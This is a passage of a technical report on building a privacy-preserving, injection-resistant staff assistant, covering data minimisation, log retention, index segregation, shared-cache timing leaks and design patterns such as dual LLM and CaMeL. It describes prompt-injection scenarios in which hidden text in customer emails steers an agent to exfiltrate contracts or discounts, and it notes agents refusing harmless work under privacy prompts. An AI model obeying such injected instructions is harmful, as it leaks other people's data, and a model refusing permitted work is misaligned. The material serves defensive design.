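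The employee sees the same answer either way, but if the tool returns her whole record, the other 58 fields also enter the context window, go to the model provider and end up in the monitoring traces. Delegated rights do not prevent this, because she is allowed to open her own record. If each of the 2,000 employees asks once in a month, that month's traces contain all 120,000 values in the HR database, when 4,000 would have been enough.

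| Stage | Lazy design | Minimised design |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | The whole HR system | One query for leave |
| Index | Every personnel file | No personnel files; the query reads the live balance |
| Retrieve | The ten nearest passages about leave, including letters to colleagues | The leave policy, and only if she asks about the rules |
| Fields in the context | All 60 | Balance and end date |
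| Send to the provider | The record, with her name and employee number | Her question and the two values |
| Log | The full context window, for years | The event, with the full text for a short period |
| Delete | When somebody remembers | Automatically, in every store |

Looking up an employee's leave balance with a fixed query is also more reliable than storing it in an index, because the indexed balance is out of date as soon as the employee books a day off. However, a fixed query can't answer every question, so an employee with an unusual one may have to ask HR.

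### Which sources to connect and index

The company can list the questions the assistant has to answer and connect only the sources those questions need. It should not leave this choice to the model. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 55 tasks that each lacked one personal detail, such as the terminal for an airport pickup. The agent could ask the user, read a public page or open a confidential account, and all three gave the same answer. Five downloadable models opened the confidential account in 30% of valid runs on average. This rose to 45% when the user was unavailable, as an employee would be if the assistant worked overnight.

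Instructing the agents to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the share of runs in which they opened the account, initially 30%, by only about one percentage point. Labelling each source by how intrusive it was lowered the share by seven points, and combining the labels with the instruction lowered it by 15. The combination is useful and takes little effort, but the agents still opened the account in about one run in seven. *GapLeak* (2026), which tested web agents under attack, also found that least-privilege instructions only partly reduced disclosure, because the agents could still access the sensitive sources.

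The company can connect a source without indexing it. Searching by meaning helps with policies, contracts and correspondence, where an employee may not know the right words. It adds little for salaries or leave balances, which a fixed query can look up exactly. The company can also exclude drafts, expired contracts and former employees' mailboxes from the index.

Starting the assistant with few data sources is safer because it is easier to add a folder later than to find and remove every copy of one from the index, caches and logs. Some employees will then ask about an old contract that the assistant cannot find. The company can count these failures and add the sources people need.

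### How much to retrieve

Giving the model plenty of context can prevent wrong answers. For example, a renewal price may depend on one email that changed the contract. If a search returns only the contract, the model will confidently give the wrong price.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often agents disclose sensitive information and how much of the necessary information they pass on. It used 125 workplace scenarios in which an agent had to find information and send it to someone. Each scenario normally included four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. Across nine models, the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item in between 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) and 50.9% (Grok-3) of cases. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is not very impressive, since it also passed on only 53% of the necessary items.

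The researchers then varied the material that GPT-5 retrieved. As they increased the number of items from one to twelve of each kind, GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive more often and passed on a smaller share of what the recipient needed. When the items were longer, GPT-5 conveyed more of the necessary information but also leaked more. This suggests retrieving fewer documents while keeping enough detail from the relevant ones. The evidence is indirect, though, because the added items also gave GPT-5 more to convey, which made the task harder. Removing irrelevant passages might change little when the question is easy.

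Telling a model to be discreet can also make it withhold information the task requires. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of cases in which GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of necessary items conveyed from 93.0% to 81.0%. With an instruction to consider the sender's and recipient's roles, the figures were 22.1% and 84.9% respectively. If code removes a sensitive item before the model sees it, the model can't disclose that item and doesn't need an instruction that might make it withhold others, but someone has to specify in advance what the code should remove.

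The company can find its own limit by running the same few hundred invented questions with twenty, ten, five and three passages, then choosing the smallest number that does not reduce accuracy. It can also let the assistant search again when the first passages do not answer the question, so that only difficult requests bring in more data.

### Which fields the model sees

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital case that closely resembles the leave question. An agent needed a patient's results for two blood tests. Its database tool accepted either a list of those two fields or a symbol meaning all fields. Claude Sonnet 4 requested all fields and also received the patient's national identity number and home address. Its answer gave only the test results, so a reviewer reading it would have seen nothing wrong. But when the researchers asked a follow-up question,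 the model disclosed the identity number.

In 1,182 such cases, none involving an attacker, the study's ten models took in data that the task did not need 7% to 52% of the time. Models that completed more tasks generally took in more unnecessary data, though GPT-5.1 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4.1 and took in less. A privacy instruction removed less than half of the problem in each of the five models that received it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that tools return only permitted fields and that the owner of the work set those fields with a privacy reviewer or similar specialist. For the leave question, the tool should therefore have no option to return the whole record.

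Models also disclose private information that a task doesn't require. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a forum and a site for developers. Each agent also received a chat, email or note that mixed details the task needed with private ones it didn't. Older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revealed irrelevant private information in about 10% to 46% of tasks. A detailed privacy prompt with worked examples reduced this to between 6% and 18%, but task success fell by two to six percentage points, mostly because the agents refused harmless work. Most leaks occurred when the agent had to write long text, which is a concern for an assistant that drafts emails.

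Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models seem more careful when asked about privacy than when they act. However, their comparison appears to use task-success scores by mistake. On the privacy scores from their main results, GPT-4o acted less carefully than it answered (64% compared with 92%), but both Llama models acted more carefully than they answered. A company therefore needs to test what its assistant does, because the assistant's answers about privacy can make it seem more or less careful than it is.

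*ToolMinimize* examined the values that three models put into tool calls for 20 everyday requests. When a user wanted to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks. The researchers built a program that checks and rewrites each call before it runs. For example, a weather service receives the name of a city instead of the address of a cancer hospital. In tests on 307 calls, the program reduced the researchers' score for unnecessary exposure by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call remained valid. A valid call can still return a less useful answer, so the tests do not rule out a loss of usefulness. Email text is the hardest case, and the program flags it for a person to review instead of rewriting it.

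| Study | What counted as a failure | No privacy guidance | Privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | Revealing irrelevant private data on a website | 10–46% of tasks | 6–18% |
| *ToolMinimize* | Putting unnecessary sensitive data in a tool call | 81–88% of calls | 36–76% |
| Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 only | Disclosing a sensitive item to the recipient | 28% of cases | 21% |
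| Zhang and colleagues, five models | Taking in data outside the task | 11–48% of cases | 7–36% |
| Biéchy and colleagues, average | Opening a confidential source unnecessarily | 30% of runs | 29%; 15% with labels |

The tasks differ too much to compare rows, and the researchers designed them to give models a chance to fail, so real failure rates may be lower. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and may also do better. Within each study, though, instructing the model left a substantial part of the problem unsolved, whereas a tool that returns only two fields works the same way with any model.

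### Redaction and pseudonymisation

Before sending a passage to the provider, the application can redact it, which means removing sensitive details. Alternatively, it can pseudonymise the passage by replacing each identifier with a stand-in. For a question about a warning letter, the steps are:

1. A program in the company finds the employee's name and number in the letter.
2. It replaces them with "Employee 1" throughout and stores the match in a separate table.
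3. The provider's model answers about "Employee 1".
4. The application puts the real name back before it shows the answer.

The company can still link "Employee 1" to the real person, so the letter is still personal data when the company holds it. The provider may also be able to identify the person from a job title and an office.

Detection programs miss many identifiers. The basic detector in *ToolMinimize*, which looks for fixed patterns, found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding a program that recognises names and other entities raised this to 73.9%. If each detection were independent, the better version would find every identifier in a letter containing five only 22% of the time (0.739⁵). The detection rates come from one design on its makers' own test, and other detectors may do better. The company can also search for the exact names and numbers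 of all 2,000 of its employees, which leaves mainly nicknames and misspellings undetected. Patterns do not help with a hospital's name that implies a diagnosis.

Redacting a prompt can do little harm to the answer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, started with heavily redacted versions of real chat prompts and restored details until the answer was as good as the one to the original prompt. With GPT-5, only 5.7% of the sensitive details had to stay unchanged, while 85.7% could be removed and 8.6% could be made more general, for example by replacing "New York" with "a city in the U.S." With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 69.7% had to stay unchanged. A weaker model running on the company's own machines may therefore require more of the sensitive details, although the data would stay in-house.

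This is an upper limit on what a company could remove, because the search compares each answer with the answer to the full prompt. When the researchers asked models to predict which details they needed, the models did poorly and tended to generalise details they could have removed. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also had little success asking a model to filter the data before each task.

Fixed rules for each kind of document are more predictable. The application can replace names and employee numbers by default, remove bank details, and keep dates because they determine whether a warning has expired. Names sometimes have to stay too, for example when an employee asks which of two managers approved a contract.

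The application can also reduce repetition between the steps of a request by dropping a tool result once the model has used it, or by replacing it with the one value that later steps need. If the model needs the removed text again, it has to repeat the search.

### Logs that can still reveal an attack

Security and data minimisation conflict most directly over logs. David C advises potentially logging the model's full input and output, for good reason. If a log records only that the assistant emailed a contract to a stranger at 09:12, investigators may not know which document contained the instruction to send it. Without the full text, they may also be unable to find other employees who received the same malicious email.

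Full logs also copy all the data that earlier stages pass on. If the application puts two fields in the context window instead of 60, the log also holds only two, so minimising data earlier reduces this conflict. The company can address what remains by keeping separate logs of events and content.

| | Event log | Content log |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Time, user, document identifiers, tools called, destination addresses, model version | Full prompts, retrieved passages, tool results and answers |
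| Retention | A year, for example | 30 days, for example |
| Readers | Security staff | Two named investigators acting together, after an alert |
| Main use | Finding unusual activity and tracing where data went | Finding the text that caused it |

The event log is still sensitive because it shows who asked about which file, but it does not contain the file. Investigators can often use its document identifiers to reconstruct an old context window from the originals. This fails if someone has deleted an original email or changed a web page.

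Encrypting the content log with separate keys limits what an intruder can read. The application encrypts each entry with a public key, which cannot decrypt it, and the security team keeps the matching private key on another system. An intruder on the application's server can then read new requests as they arrive but not the previous month's. If the company changes keys daily and destroys each private key after 30 days, entries older than that become unreadable, even in backups. Automated monitoring has to examine the text before the application encrypts it. If the monitoring raises an alert, the system can copy that conversation into a case file with a longer retention period.

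Some attacks, such as the Drift thefts, last for months, longer than the content log is kept. A company that usually takes 60 days to notice an intrusion should either keep the content for longer than 30 days or detect intrusions sooner. It could also vary the period by source, keeping full text longer for requests that involve outside email, where injections are likely to arrive, and deleting it sooner for employees' personal questions to HR.

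### When to delete

Whenever the application copies material from a document into an indexed passage, cached answer or saved note, it should attach an expiry date and the original document's identifier. When HR deletes a warning letter, a program can then find the copies and delete them on the same day. Without these identifiers, somebody has to search each store for the employee's name and will miss copies that refer to him only by his job title.

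Data is hard to delete from a fine-tuned model, so the company should keep personnel records out of the training data. Backups need to be deleted after a fixed period, and whoever restores one has to repeat the deletions made since it was created. A lawsuit may require the company to keep certain records, so the system should be able to suspend deletion for those records alone.

The company can test deletion with an invented employee. It creates a record for him, asks the assistant several questions about him, deletes the record and then searches the index, caches, memory, logs and test sets for his name. Published benchmarks can't replace this test, because each one reviewed in *Agents That Know Too Much* tests only one part of a system, such as its tools or its memory.

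## Keeping users, customers and sensitivity levels apart

The company can't remove its salary list through data minimisation, because payroll needs it every month. Segregation protects the data the company must keep by separating data, users or functions so that a failure in one does not expose the others.

### Forms of segregation and the standards behind them

| Form | Rule | In the running example |
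|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know | People see only what their current work requires, whatever their rank | An account manager sees her own customers' contracts, not every contract |
| By tenant | One customer organisation never receives another's data | A supplier that rents out the assistant keeps each company's index, history and cache apart |
| By sensitivity | Fewer people and programs can reach data with a higher label | Disciplinary files are not in the same index as the staff handbook |
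| Network segmentation | Each computer can connect only to the ones it needs | The test server has no route to the HR database |

Limiting access to people who need the information is stricter than relying on existing permissions, because oversharing leaves many files open to people who do not need them. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells software for policing AI agents, as saying that Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it.

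General security standards cover most of these forms. ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on segregating networks (8.22), and NIST's SP 800-53 has controls on the flow of information between parts of a system (AC-4) and on network boundaries (SC-7).

The European standards body ETSI published TS 104 223, on AI security, in April 2025 and made it a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each permission. They must also review their access controls for data, models and APIs. Developers must work in dedicated, technically separated environments, and non-public training data may exist only there. None of the provisions mentions tenants or search indexes, so a company could comply and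 still have to design its own retrieval rules.

The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 is more relevant to the staff assistant's problems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to separate agents by function, put high-risk agents in distinct domains, and give agents no write access to logs. In their customer-support scenario, the attacker exploits an out-of-date permission check, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because nothing separates them from the support agent.

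NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, advisory guidance based on the ETSI standard, suggests asking at the start of a project which data should be out of bounds. It also recommends strictly separating the development environment from live systems and giving it equivalent access controls. For the staff assistant, a test server with real HR records would need the same protection as the HR system.

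### Why the rule has to act before the model reads

Suppose interns are not allowed to see salaries. If that rule is only in the system prompt, the model may not follow it. No prompt can extract the salary list from the model if code leaves the list out of the context window.

Some designs use a second model to check whether a user's role allows a request and its answer. *ARBITER* (2025) tested language models on this task with a set of invented roles, and they were right 85% of the time. At that rate, 2,000 employees each making twenty requests a day would get 6,000 wrong decisions daily, some exposing data and others refusing legitimate work. Newer models may do better, but an employee, or anyone who plants a hidden instruction, can still try to persuade them.

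*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, also reports that permission checks inside the database were more dependable than filters that judge the meaning of a request. The permission checks completely stopped searches from returning another tenant's passages. One confidentiality filter's recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, fell to 74% when users did not name the project they were asking about.

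### One index, several, or none

| Design | Where the permission check happens | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index with permission tags | The vector store compares each passage's tags with the user's groups | A wrong or outdated tag exposes the passage | Files with many overlapping audiences |
| Separate indexes | The application opens only the indexes the user may search | Shared documents need a copy in each index, and results need merging | Tenants, and a few very sensitive classes |
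| Live search in the source systems | Each system applies its own current rules | Slower, and often limited to keywords | HR records, and anything whose permissions change often |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the problem with a claims officer who is allowed to read claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. According to the paper, tags are adequate if somebody makes sure they are correct, and separate indexes are strong enough for the most sensitive classes of data. Its example combines tags with a second check after the search and puts restricted material in a separate index.

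Separate indexes take more storage and are harder to update when audiences overlap. According to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), a database with one partition per role stores a passage *m* times if *m* roles share it. A 500-passage staff handbook shared by twelve roles would take up 6,000 entries, and every correction or deletion would have to reach all twelve copies. Tenants rarely share documents, so giving each tenant its own index causes little duplication.

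Separate indexes need separate keys, so that one stolen key does not open them all. If they share a key, a programming error that selects the wrong index can also show one tenant's files to another.

Live search avoids making an extra copy of the data, and if it runs with the user's delegated rights, the source system controls what that user can see. But if the contract system can only match keywords, an employee who asks about "ending a contract early" may miss a clause headed "termination for convenience".

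The staff assistant could use all three designs. It would read HR data live through fixed queries, search contracts and shared files in one tagged index, and search the legal team's files on disputes and acquisitions in a separate index on its own network segment.

### Filtering before and after the search

For the tagged index, a safe retrieval procedure has five steps:

1. The application takes the employee's identity from her login and asks the company's directory which groups she belongs to now.
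2. The vector store excludes every passage whose tags do not match her groups, and ranks the rest by how close they are to her question.
3. The application asks the source system whether she may open the originals of the ten best passages today, and drops any that it refuses.
4. If too few remain, the application checks the next passages in the ranking.
5. The application builds the context window from the passages that passed.

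Developers sometimes skip step 2 because it is easier to search everything and remove forbidden passages afterwards. Suppose the search picks the ten best passages from the whole company, and the employee may read a fifth of all documents. If permission is unrelated to relevance, the number she may read averages

10 × 0.2 = 2

and the chance that she may read none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The application would have to fetch 50 passages to end up with ten on average, and it would still have fewer than ten 44% of the time.

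In practice, permission and relevance are related. When an account manager asks about renewals, most of the closest passages come from contracts she can open, so eight of the ten retrieved passages might pass the permission check. When she asks about redundancies, most of the closest passages come from HR files she can't open, so none of the ten might pass, even though the public redundancy policy ranks fifteenth.

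Filtering only after the search also makes that filter the only safeguard, because the store has already returned the forbidden passages to the application. If the filter fails, they reach the model. The filter is still useful as a second check. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a design that applies it just before assembling the context, so that the model never receives a document the user is not cleared to read.

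Filtering before the search is difficult in large vector stores because they do not compare a question with every passage. Many link each passage to similar ones and follow the links towards the closest match. This path can break if the user is not allowed to read most of the passages along it. Specialised indexes add links to keep permitted passages reachable, but *Don't Stir the Pot!* finds that one index with filtering after the search is more efficient when a user is allowed to read most of the collection.

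Some assistants also search a knowledge graph, which records links between people, projects and documents. A contract that the employee is allowed to read can link to a personnel file that she is not allowed to read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks permission at the starting point and at every link it follows.

### Stale permissions and derived data

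Permissions change when somebody restricts a document or an employee changes jobs. If each passage's tag lists individual readers, one job change can mean rewriting the tags on thousands of passages, and the employee may keep their old access until the rewriting finishes. Tagging passages with groups instead lets an administrator change one group's membership, and the next search uses the new list.

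Group tags do not help when the document's own access list changes, because the index keeps the old tag until its next update. The check in step 3 covers that interval. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of defences, also describes checking permissions again before retrieved text reaches the model. Checking ten originals takes little time compared with generating an answer. If the source system does not respond, the safe choice is for the assistant to leave the passage out and tell the employee that the search may be incomplete.

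Neither check covers text that has already left the index. An employee who moves from HR to sales still has her old conversations with the assistant, and these may include salaries. The application can store the identifiers of the documents behind each answer and check her access to them again when she reopens the conversation.

Derived data can also end up with a lower sensitivity label than its sources. Suppose an HR officer asks the model for a summary of this year's grievances and saves it in a project folder labelled "internal". The summary takes on the folder's label, although every source document was confidential. The indexing program copies it that night, and the next day any employee can find it.

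The high-water mark, a long-established rule for classified systems, gives an output the highest label of any of its inputs. The same reasoning applies to access lists, so only people who may open every source should be able to open the summary. Since nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced an answer, the application has to treat everything in the context window as an input. One confidential memo that had no effect on the answer would then make a harmless summary confidential. Employees soon find that everything they write has the top label and stop taking labels seriously.

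Retrieving fewer passages reduces this over-labelling. The company also needs someone with authority to lower a label after reading the text. Even the highest label among the sources can be too low, because ordinary documents can together reveal a secret that none of them contains.

### Documented failures

In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in a software library that fetched users' data from a cache. If a request ended at the wrong moment, its data stayed in a shared connection and could go to the next user. The bug may also have exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI then added a check that data from the cache belonged to the user who had requested it.

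Customers have also received each other's data. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, took its new MCP server offline because a flaw could show one customer's data to users at another. The flaw affected about 1,000 customers. The Cloudflare leak of 2026 also exposed data between customers. In all three cases the fault was in code around the model, so better instructions to the model would not have prevented it.

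Microsoft 365 Copilot had a narrower failure, reported in early 2026. Companies can set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing emails and files with a chosen label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which blamed a "code issue" for letting Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such a policy. Customers had reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. CPO Magazine gives 20 February as the end of the affected period.

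The emails came from users' own folders, and Microsoft maintains that the summaries reached only people who could already read the messages. That is plausible given which folders the bug affected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that inboxes were unaffected, but that sent messages presumably included threads with incoming mail. The bug therefore did not show one employee's email to another, though the word "exposed" might suggest it did.

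It was still a failure of segregation, because Copilot processed emails that the companies had decided it should not process. Once the text was in the context window, an attacker could have used a hidden instruction in another email to try to send it out, although no such theft is known.

The Office365ITPros article describes a test, run after the fix, that involved sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The same reply about somebody else's file would reveal that the file exists. The company can copy the test by putting an invented labelled item in every folder and store, then asking about each one after every update.

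### Timing leaks from shared caches

A cache can leak information through response times even if it never returns data to the wrong person. Model providers often save the intermediate calculations for the opening of a request and reuse them when a later request starts with exactly the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the speedup on a small model with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds to arrive without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. If two tenants share a cache, one can send a guess at the other's text and judge from the response time whether the guess was right.

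Applications build many prompts from templates, such as a request for the transactions on a given account in a given month. According to Addagada, an attacker who knows the template can test with a single request whether a particular account number was recently in use. Guessing entirely unknown text is much harder. Some systems compare text in blocks of 16 tokens, and an unknown block has about 10⁸³ possible contents.

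Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts that should and should not have been in the cache, and detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, but its chat model shared a cache only within each organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the findings to them.

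These results are two years old, and some providers now publicly describe how they separate customers' caches. According to Google Cloud's *prompt caching* page, caches for Anthropic's Claude models are unique to each customer's project. This keeps other companies out, but if a whole company uses one project, an employee could in principle still test guesses about a colleague's request. Giving HR its own project can reduce this risk.

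The time difference is not always detectable. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that it grew with longer shared text and larger models, and shrank on faster hardware. It almost disappeared on a busy server, because waiting in the queue took longer than the calculation the cache saved. An attacker would therefore do better when the server is quiet.

Giving every user a separate cache stops the leak but slows the service. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that isolation increased the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters at moderate load. Researchers have proposed cheaper defences:

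- **Selective isolation.** Pennas and colleagues separate only the text that several users reuse in a suspicious way. Compared with isolating every user, this gave up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delay.
- **Delay.** Yan and Zhang use the cache as normal but hold back answers to suspicious requests, so that they look uncached.
- **A later boundary.** Addagada shares the standard opening, such as the system prompt, and separates users from the point where their text differs. By Addagada's estimate, this keeps 93% of the speed benefit when 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are common to everyone, but only 63% when 1,500 are.

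The inventors of these defences evaluated them themselves, and they calculated the last figure rather than measuring it in a test. Customers of a hosted model cannot install any of the defences, but they can ask the provider who else shares their cache. An application that keeps its own cache of finished answers and matches questions by similarity needs a separate index for each user or group.

### What separation costs, and who may approve a crossing

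Every compartment needs its own index, backups, monitoring and updates. A company of 2,000 people can probably look after three compartments better than thirty.

Separation also causes a problem when a question needs data from two compartments. For example, an operations manager might ask which customer contracts name an engineer who is on long-term sick leave. The contract index has the names and the HR system has the absences, but she is allowed to open only the contracts. The assistant cannot answer without combining the two, which would reveal colleagues' health information to someone outside HR.

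Sharing less data across the boundary is often enough. HR could provide a fixed query that takes an engineer's name and returns only "available" or "unavailable until 1 March". The manager could then plan the work, although a long absence might still let her guess the reason.

The people responsible for the data should approve any crossing. ETSI calls those who control data permissions Data Custodians, and recommends that developers verify that the controls the custodians specified are in the system. NCSC-IE asks whether data owners took part in the design decisions. For the manager's question, the head of HR and the owner of the contract repository should both agree. The developers have an interest in making the assistant more useful, so they should not approve a crossing alone, and the model should never approve one.

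The approval should name the fields that may cross, the people who may see the result and the date it expires. Code should enforce those terms, and the answer should keep the stricter of the two sensitivity labels. In an emergency, such as a safety incident at night, the company can let a duty manager allow a crossing for an hour, with an automatic notice to both data owners.

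## Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive data and actions

Even when access rules stop one employee from opening another's records, a customer's email can still steer an assistant that an authorised employee is using. Filters and model training are meant to recognise hostile text, but attackers who adapt keep getting past them. David C therefore advises designers to rely more on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) are stricter. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they say that once a model has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. Such a design does not have to detect which emails are hostile, because it treats every outside email as potentially hostile.

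### Two simple rules

David C repeats the privilege-drop rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. If the context window holds text from several people, the model should keep only the privileges that all of them share.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

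- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context window. An agent that needs all three properties should act only under the supervision of a person or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers changes such as deleting a file or altering a contract.

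| Feature of the staff assistant | Privilege-drop rule | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Tell an employee her leave balance | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summarise a customer's email on screen | Allowed, if the model can open nothing that the customer could not | Allowed |
| Compare that email with other customers' prices | Forbidden | Allowed, if the answer cannot leave the account manager's screen |
| Answer the email from the customer's own contract and send the reply | The model may read the contract but not send from her mailbox | Needs supervision |
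| Change a contract record because a customer's email asks for it | Forbidden | Needs supervision |
| Email employees about unused leave, using HR data only | Allowed | Allowed |

The looser rule offers less protection in the price comparison, because a hostile email could make the model report false prices to the account manager. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an answer.

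The renewal reminder, the assistant's first task in the running example, also has all three properties, because the search returns customers' emails along with the contract. The company could fix this by leaving email out of the search and taking the renewal date from a database field that only its staff fill in.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The timing of such a switch matters, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows with a software-checked proof for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. If, by the first untrusted read, a monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call, the injection cannot reveal anything that the agent would not have revealed anyway.

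The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the private data does not affect when the model obeys the injection, and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages. If the monitor withdraws the tools after the agent reads an email but before it opens a confidential file, an injection can still send out private data that the agent already had. Meta's switch is therefore safe only if the session starts with no private data, including in saved memory.

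### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They instead describe six designs for more limited agents.

| Pattern | Restriction | Possible use in the staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Picking the leave query, whose result the application displays |
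| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside text | Answering one customer's email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited value, such as yes or no | Finding which of 300 supplier emails contain invoices |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Sending a colleague a summary of a customer's complaint |
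| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before outside text arrives | Sending a reminder to each of a customer's contacts |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answering an employee who has pasted in a customer's message |

**Plan-then-execute.** Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to answer a buyer's question about delivery terms. Before opening the buyer's message, the model commits to three calls: read the message, read his contract, and send a reply to his address. Ordinary code refuses any other call. If the message contains a hidden instruction to look up other customers' discounts, the model may propose the search, but the application will not run it.

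The model still writes the reply after reading the message, so hidden text in the message can change what the reply says. The hidden text can do more damage if the plan contains an open-ended search, because it can then influence the search terms, and the reply to the buyer can include the results. The plan should therefore fix the customer number and the recipient as well as the tool names.

In the **dual LLM** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the employee's request and can call tools. It delegates reading outside text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, such as "summary", and the privileged model receives only the variable's name. It can request that "summary" be emailed to the legal team, and ordinary code inserts the text when sending the email. The privileged model never receives the hidden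 instruction, so it cannot follow it.

However, the quarantined model can still return a false value. If it is used to find the address a document should be sent to, hidden text can make it return the attacker's address.

### CaMeL, step by step

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits a Google DeepMind paper with pointing out this flaw in his design. That paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to send the draft renewal to the contact named in the buyer's last email.

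1. The planner, a model that sees her request but no emails or documents, writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the email, extracts the contact's address, fetches the draft and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and has to return a value in the form of an email address. The interpreter tags this address as derived from the buyer's email.
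4. The interpreter fetches the draft and tags it as readable by the account manager, the legal team and the buyer's company.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If the address belongs to someone who may read the draft, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter blocks it or asks the account manager.

A hidden instruction to send other customers' discounts has no effect, because no line of the program fetches them. If hidden text makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the policy check can catch it.

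The design can also reduce how much data a model provider receives. The planner's provider sees the request but not the email or the draft. Reading an email is easier than writing the program, so the quarantined model could be a smaller one that the company runs on its own machines.

### Older rules for secrecy and integrity

Computer scientists worked out the rules behind these tags in the 1970s, largely for military systems:

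- **Bell and LaPadula, for secrecy:** do not read data above your clearance, and do not write data to a lower level.
- **Biba, for integrity:** do not read data less trustworthy than yourself, and do not write to data more trustworthy than yourself.

An assistant breaks the secrecy rule if it emails salary information to a customer, and the integrity rule if it changes a contract record because of something in a customer's email.

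*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data for both secrecy and integrity. When FIDES combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program first. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables so that the planner does not see them.

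This is awkward when the next step depends on what an email contains. For example, a user may ask the assistant to create a calendar entry if anyone has requested a meeting. In the researchers' design, a quarantined model reads the emails and returns only "true" or "false", which the planner may see. If the answer is "true", the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. A hostile email could still create a false meeting, but a true-or-false value is too small to carry an instruction. Letting the planner see that value still strictly breaks the integrity rule, so the company needs a policy that permits it.

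### Security and completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Debenedetti and colleagues' own evaluation found CaMeL much more secure than marking or tool filtering, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

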